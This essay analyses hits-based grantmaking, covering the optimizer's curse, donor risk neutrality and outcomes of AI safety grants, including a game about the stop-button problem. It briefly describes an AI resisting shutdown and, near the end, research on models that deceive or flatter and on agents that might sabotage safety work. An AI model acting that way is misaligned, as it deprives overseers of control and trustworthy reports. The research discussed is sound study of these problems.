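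*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied on NIH grants. It gave more weight to the NIH scientists whose earlier records most resembled those of the HHMI group. It then compared changes in each group's output over time, so that a constant difference in talent would not affect the result.

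HHMI scientists published about 39% more papers than expected and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. They also had more flops, with 35% more papers that were cited less than the scientist's own least-cited earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues took this as a sign that HHMI scientists were making riskier bets, and not merely that HHMI had picked rising stars. The scientists' research topics also changed in ways that suggested more exploration.

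The increase in flops is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it appears, because total output rose by about as much. A typical paper was no more likely to flop, but the share of papers in the top 1% rose by roughly 40%. The scientists seem to have gained more hits without a higher rate of flops, which is a better result than hits-based funders expect.

Tolerance of failure may not be the cause, either. HHMI also gives its scientists more money for longer, and it selects people who have already succeeded. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and questions how much of it comes from picking people who would have done well anyway. Matching scientists on their past records can't fully answer this if HHMI's reviewers saw promise that the records did not show. The blog also expresses doubt that a programme for a small elite could work on a larger scale.

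Citations partly reflect prestige as well. Bob Grant, a journalist at *The Scientist*, reported on a later study that Azoulay co-wrote of more than 3,600 papers by 424 HHMI investigators. Papers published just before an appointment received 12% more citations than expected, although the appointment could not have improved them. A small increase in citations can produce a larger increase in the number of highly cited papers. If the number of papers above a citation threshold is inversely proportional to the square of that threshold, which is roughly true of highly cited papers, 12% more citations would put about 25% more papers above it. That would explain a substantial part of the 96% gain, but far from all of it.

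A funder that tolerates failure still has to decide which failures to excuse. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, model a scientific community that can't observe how hard researchers work or how much risk they take, so it can't tell whether a failed project was a bold attempt or a lazy one. Rewarding only success encourages researchers to work hard but discourages them from taking risks, while protecting them from the consequences of failure does the opposite. HHMI reduces the problem by choosing scientists who have already proved themselves, and Coefficient Giving's preference for strong track records may help in the same way.

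### Why the best-looking grant disappoints

Coefficient Giving's suspicion that it is too optimistic has a statistical basis. Even if a funder's estimates are too high as often as they are too low, the grants at the top of its list will tend to be overestimated, because overestimating a project helps it get there. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so it overstates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average.

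*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that an inflated estimate doesn't always lead to a bad decision. If all the estimates are equally unreliable and the funder has no other reason to favour one project over another, the project with the highest estimate is still the best choice. But when some estimates are much noisier than others, the noisy ones are more likely to be highest, and the funder may choose the wrong project.

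Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior, which is what one would have expected before making the estimate. Karnofsky proposed the same kind of correction in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. Coverage Critic (2019) notes that Karnofsky did not directly mention the optimizer's curse.

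Suppose that the true values of possible grants follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If an estimate's error is also normally distributed, with standard deviation s, then:

adjusted value = estimate × 1 / (1 + s²)

| Estimate | Error (s) | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 3 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
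| 2 | 0.5 | 80% | 1.6 |

A grant with an estimated value of 2 and an error of 0.5 is therefore better than one with an estimated value of 10 and an error of 3. Karnofsky used the formula to dismiss Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens astronomical harm if refused. If the error is as large as the estimate, the formula reduces a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so more extravagant claims deserve less weight.

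The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), simulated a choice among 30 charitable projects. Half had well-grounded estimates and half had speculative ones with errors four times as large, but the two types were equally good on average. The project with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time. Donors who chose the highest estimate among only the well-grounded projects saved nearly twice as many lives as those who chose the highest overall.

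#### Fat tails change the answer

All of this depends on the bell curve, under which a true value of 10 would be practically impossible. Hits-based giving assumes a fat-tailed distribution, in which such grants are rare but exist. In a comment on Karnofsky's 2011 post, Toby Ord, a philosopher who founded the charity Giving What We Can, objected that the bell curve was wrong for some of the post's cases.

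The choice of distribution can reverse the ranking. Suppose that 1% of grants are worth 10 and the rest are worth nothing. The average is still close to 0 and the standard deviation is still about 1. But the grant with an estimate of 10 and an error of 3 now has a 72% chance of being a hit, and its adjusted value is 7.2 instead of 1. The grant with an estimate of 2 and an error of 0.5 is almost certainly worthless, with an estimate that is too high by chance. If only one grant in 10,000 is a hit, however, the first grant's adjusted value falls to about 0.25. The case for long shots therefore depends on how common hits are, which Wildeford had tried to find out.

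Funders can rarely measure this directly. titotal points out that they see only estimates, which mix real differences with errors, and that projects often share the same mistaken assumptions. Partly for these reasons, GiveWell makes no general correction for the curse, but it discounts some weak evidence. For example, it multiplies the estimated benefit of treating children for intestinal worms by 0.13 because the estimate rests largely on follow-ups to a single experiment.

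Karnofsky responded by relying less on formulas. He accepted the goal of maximising expected value but thought that explicit calculations with rough inputs were a poor way to pursue it. Karnofsky (2012), in *Trading Off Upside vs. Track Record*, added that the chance of success was much easier to judge than the size of a win. His example was a venture firm that had turned down Airbnb because it wasn't sure how big the company would get. By 2016 he trusted specialists who knew a field deeply. This may well produce better estimates, but it doesn't remove the curse. A funder who ranks projects by instinct will still tend to choose the ones that instinct overrates, as titotal observes, and will find the errors harder to trace.

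### Should donors be neutral about risk?

Even with perfect estimates, a donor could prefer saving 500 lives for certain to a 10% chance of saving 5,000. Karnofsky's indifference between the two follows if every life counts equally, since the last of the 5,000 then matters as much as the first. But the first million dollars given to a cause usually does more good than the hundredth million.

Effective altruists often argue that most donors can ignore this. A $1 million gift to a cause that receives $1 billion from others barely changes how useful the next dollar will be, so the donor should maximise the expected amount they give. Suppose that the good a cause achieves grows with the logarithm of its total funding, so that each doubling adds the same amount of good. A donor is offered a bet that doubles their money 51% of the time and loses it all otherwise. The bet is worth taking if the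 donor's money is less than about 4% of what others give, so the donor with $1 million should accept it and one with $1 billion should refuse.

The argument therefore fits small donors to popular causes better than a large foundation. Hits-based funders look for neglected causes, where they may supply much of the money themselves. When Open Philanthropy began funding work on farm animals, the largest advocacy groups in the field had budgets of only a few million dollars a year. Small donors can't rely on the argument either if they all hold the same risky investment, because the cause would lose all their donations at once if that investment failed.

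Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and for a time one of effective altruism's largest donors, took risk neutrality much further. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a hypothetical game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything would disappear. Bankman-Fried said he would play, assuming the new world was a real addition, and would keep playing double or nothing.

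Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by 22%. But the chance of having anything left after ten rounds is 0.51 to the power of 10, or about 1 in 840. All of the expected value comes from that one case, in which there are 1,024 Earths. A gambler following the Kelly criterion would stake only 2% of their money on each round at these odds.

Bankman-Fried cared about the average outcome, not the typical one, so that rule doesn't prove him wrong on his own terms. But his position requires great confidence in the odds. If the true chance of winning is 49%, ten rounds reduce the expected value by 18% and still almost certainly destroy everything. FTX collapsed later in 2022, and a jury convicted him the following year of defrauding its customers and others. He had gambled with other people's money, so the collapse is not a fair test of risk neutrality among honest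 donors. Karnofsky had ruled out deception in his 2016 essay, warning that people convinced of unconventional ideas had often done great harm by ignoring ordinary ethics.

Hits-based giving doesn't require anyone to stake everything repeatedly, since a foundation, like a venture fund, can make its bets side by side.

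## AI safety grants that are expected to fail, 2017 to 2026

AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, has some of the clearest examples of hits-based giving. The Long-Term Future Fund, which grew out of effective altruism, makes many small grants in this field, often to people working alone. In a question-and-answer session, the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) called its approach hits-based and said it would back projects "that are likely not to work out". Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023, an average of about $37,000 each.

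The fund's managers set a higher bar for renewing a grant than for making a first one, much as Soros exited losing trades. Suppose a project needs $40,000 for a trial and another $400,000 to finish, and one trial in ten goes well. Ten trials and one continuation cost $800,000, while funding all ten projects in full would cost $4.4 million. This approach depends on trials showing which project deserves more money, and early research often doesn't show that.

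Members of the same team later started the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which compares itself to a venture capital firm. Its example of a good long shot is a niche policy proposal that governments may ignore completely but might adopt. However, its scoring method favours projects that every manager quite likes over those that one manager thinks could be enormous. Managers score each application from −5 to +5, and the fund approves it if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. At a threshold of 2.5, an application that one manager rates +5 and three others rate +1 fails, while one that all four rate +3 passes.

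### What became of 23 early grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, the researcher Nuño Sempere (2021) looked into what the fund's early grantees had achieved. He covered two rounds of grants, from November 2018 and April 2019, so every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and sorted the other 23 as follows.

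| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| Met expectations | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Failed | 3 | $110,000 | 13% |
| Too little information to judge | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

Sempere relied mostly on brief internet searches and did not contact most grantees. When he followed up on some who seemed to have produced nothing, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

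He put the success rate at 30 to 40% and found it intuitively disappointing, though he added that the fund might be taking the right amount of risk. In his table, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations, and they received about 40% of the money. The rate rises to 65% if the six grants with very little information are left out. Six of the 23 grants (26%) beat expectations.

A commenter reacted in the opposite way to Sempere, thinking such positive results meant the fund wasn't taking enough risk. Managers who prefer safe-looking projects might get many modest successes and miss the rare outliers that matter most. After more discussion, the commenter decided this reaction was probably mistaken, because the share of grants that beat expectations is a poor measure of how large the successes were.

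The 23 grants cost $803,650. If each of the 11 successes did as much good as $50,000 spent elsewhere, the fund lost about $250,000. If one of them did as much good as $2 million, the fund did well even if the other 22 grants achieved nothing. Sempere's categories fit either case, and he agreed that leaving out total value was one of the weaker parts of the exercise.

A low success rate could be a good sign only in special circumstances, such as when a fund must choose between safe projects with small payoffs and long shots with enormous ones. Failures would then suggest that the fund had mostly backed long shots. If the value of grants varies more smoothly, with many small successes and a few large ones, a higher success rate should raise our opinion of a fund.

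Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (another large AI safety funder) and Manifund (a platform for smaller grants) do not appear to have published any evaluation in 2025 or 2026 that totals the value of their AI safety successes. None of the three winning bets that Coefficient Giving advertises is in AI safety. An advocate who had built up the Center for AI Policy, an American lobbying group that depended on such funders, complained that the five largest institutional donors used no formal criteria for most grants on AI policy. The advocate also explained that these funders learn slowly because they can't count cases as a malaria charity can. A catastrophe from AI either happens or doesn't, and once it happens it may be too late to change the grants.

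Even the people who made the grants are often unsure. Linchuan Zhang, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, recommended $200,000 for Manifold Markets, a forecasting site. In notes included by Bergal and colleagues, Zhang described feeling shaky about the grant at first and "really good" about it later. By June 2023 Zhang was more confused about the grant's value, although the company was performing at least as well as expected.

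### The $100,000 video game

In July 2022 the fund gave $100,000 to Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game about the stop-button problem. An AI system built to achieve a goal may have reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal if they do. The game was meant to explain this to the public and people in technical jobs. A critic later complained that little had come of it, and that Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had already explained the problem clearly in 2017.

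The manager who had led the evaluation agreed that the grant was bad in retrospect and said they probably would not make it again, partly because of the missing output and partly because money had become scarcer. The fund had made the grant when donations, including some from FTX, were unusually plentiful and good projects were hard to find. But the manager defended this kind of bet, on the grounds that most such early-stage ventures produce little and that $100,000 pays for only about two to five months of engineering at market rates. Another manager believed that the developer had put in the promised hours. The fund had not paid the grant in stages. It would now probably tie payments to concrete results, although agreeing on those results can double the time an application takes.

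Even if the developer had finished a popular game, people would still have disagreed about its value. *Universal Paperclips*, in which the player is an AI that makes paper clips, attracted more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One participant in the discussion knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it, but another knew several people who had found the ideas through the game and guessed that it would have been worth over $100,000.

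Miles's videos offer a rough comparison. The fund had given him $39,000 in the rounds that Sempere studied, and Sempere estimated that the videos cost 7 to 30 cents per view. At 30 cents, $100,000 buys about 330,000 views. To match that on average, a game with a one-in-ten chance of working would need 3.3 million players if it succeeded, assuming that playing it did as much good as watching a video. Playing for several hours might do more good, but the game would have needed either a very large audience or a much deeper effect on its players.

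### Fifty bets or one

A single failure like this is weak evidence about a fund with hundreds of grants. If each grant has a 5% chance of being a hit and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one hit among n grants is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 40% for ten grants and 92% for fifty. This chance changes greatly when the outcomes depend on one another.

| Portfolio | Average number of hits | Chance of at least one |
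|---|---|---|
| 10 independent grants | 0.5 | 40% |
| 50 independent grants | 2.5 | 92% |
| 50 grants that share an assumption with a 50% chance of being true | 2.5 | 50% |
| 50 grants in five groups, each succeeding or failing as one | 2.5 | 23% |
| 50 grants that all succeed or fail together | 2.5 | 5% |

In the third row, each grant has a 10% chance if the assumption is true and none if it is false, so its overall chance is still 5%. Adding more grants of the same kind cannot raise the chance of a hit above 50%, which is the chance that the assumption is true. AI safety projects often share assumptions, for example that future systems will work much like today's language models, or that researchers can detect a model's intentions by examining its internal workings. A funder who treats such projects as independent will be too confident that at least one will succeed.

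One remedy is for funders to support work they doubt. Oliver Habryka, another manager at the fund, strongly disagreed with the direction of most of Alexander Turner's research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He still thought the grants to Turner were probably among the fund's best in recent years. Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected from an approach he had thought fruitless, and Habryka considered it especially important to reward work that showed he was partly wrong.

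Funders can depend on one another too. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, and the fund raised its standards late that year as the money available to the field fell. Under the new standards, it would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year.

Time also limits the number of bets. If grants take two years to show results and a funder can afford ten at once, it can make fifty grants in ten years, with a 92% chance of at least one hit. In four years it can make only twenty, with a 64% chance. A richer funder could make all fifty at the start, but couldn't learn from one round before choosing the next.

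### When the payoff has a ceiling

A venture fund with three huge winners earns about three times as much as a fund with one. Much AI safety funding instead aims to prevent a single catastrophe, and its benefit is how much it lowers the probability of that catastrophe. If the probability is 10%, all grants combined can lower it by at most 10 percentage points. A grant that is certain to lower it by 0.1 points is as good as one with a 10% chance of lowering it by a full point, so higher variance doesn't by itself make a grant better.

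Each success also leaves less risk for the next one to remove. If two discoveries each halve the remaining risk, the first might lower it from 10% to 5%, and the second only from 5% to 2.5%.

This makes spreading the bets more important. A funder who valued every hit equally would be indifferent between the four portfolios of fifty grants in the table, since each averages 2.5 hits. If one hit solves the problem and further hits add nothing, the independent portfolio is about 18 times as good as the one in which all the grants succeed or fail together.

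The ceiling matters much less to someone choosing a single small grant. If a typical successful grant lowers the risk by 0.001 points, another could achieve a thousand times as much and still remove only one point of the ten. Payoffs can therefore differ greatly without coming near the ceiling, and long shots can still be the best choices. A funder that supports much of the field has more reason to worry about overlap between grants.

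### Bets that do harm

A failed grant can do harm beyond wasting money. Suppose a successful grant brings a net gain worth 20 times its cost. If failure wastes only the grant, the break-even success rate is 1/21, or about 5%. If failure also does damage worth nine times the grant's cost, the total loss is 10 times the cost, and the break-even rate rises to 10/30, or about 33%.

The most disputed example is Open Philanthropy's March 2017 grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Karnofsky also joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to matter more than the research the grant would fund. It thought OpenAI could become one of the leading developers of advanced AI and wanted to influence how it handled the risks. The announcement disclosed that Karnofsky lived with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who also advised Open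 Philanthropy, and was engaged to Amodei's sister.

Critics argued that the grant gave money and respectability to a company that sped up the race to build powerful AI. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, and its competitors hurried to catch up after it released ChatGPT in 2022. How much the grant is to blame depends on what would have happened without it. The $30 million grant was nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million in donations that OpenAI later said it had received, although its founders had announced pledges of $1 billion. Microsoft's later investment of billions mattered far more, and OpenAI might well have secured it without the grant.

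The grant's benefit is just as hard to establish. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Two years later the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within days, so a board seat may have carried less power than it seemed to in 2017. An investor would count OpenAI as a huge hit, but its success is what the critics object to. If they are right, a hit rate based on whether grantees flourish would wrongly count the grant as a hit.

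The AI Risk Mitigation Fund says it tries to reject applications with a high enough chance of a large downside. It worries most about work that would speed up AI progress or make dangerous systems look safe. These judgements are seldom clear-cut. Caleb Parikh of the Long-Term Future Fund recommended $72,827 for a workshop in Japan run by the AI company Conjecture, though he was unsure whether it would give the company too much influence. Reviewers also use the same judgement to screen out harmful projects as to pick promising ones, so a reviewer who is too hopeful about a project may well underestimate its dangers.

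### Can anyone pick the hits in advance?

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested that judgement in *TASTE* by asking ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence in both scores. They estimated that other researchers would agree with that researcher's preference 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most models did no better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both ranked among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

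The human figure makes the experts look better than they were, because the selection kept the clearest cases. Baig and colleagues found that, before the discussions and without any filter for confidence, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked the proposals over. The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the test measures whether experts agree rather than whether they are right.

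Even modest accuracy would be valuable. Suppose 5% of applications are future hits, and a reviewer classifies both hits and failures correctly 77% of the time. About 15% of the approved projects would then be hits, three times the rate from choosing at random. At 60% accuracy, only about 7% would be. Reviewers who agree with each other 77% of the time may be less accurate than that, particularly if they share mistaken assumptions.

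AI does much better once someone has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research tasks and measured how efficiently they designed experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts, at roughly a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's run.

Cheaper experiments make failures more affordable. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, AI agents did 800 hours of research for about $18,000, or $22 an hour including model training. At that price, the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant would buy nearly 1,700 hours. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner then had agents work on ten faults in small AI models, such as deception and flattery. The agents cost about $4 an hour, excluding model training,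 compared with $150 for the human researchers. Each method took only about half an hour to train, so the agents could discard one after another.

The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven faults for which the researchers had made proposals. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues also point out that the winning score was probably too high because it was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, an example of the optimizer's curse. But the gains were not just noise, since the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model for all ten faults on a separate test that the agents had not seen.

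A funder could accept a very low hit rate on experiments like these because a test soon identifies the failures. Much safety research has no such test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated research could produce badly misleading safety cases, the arguments and evidence that developers use to show that a system is safe. This could happen even if the AI agents were not trying to sabotage the work. The researchers would then count the work as a hit and might release a dangerous system because of it.
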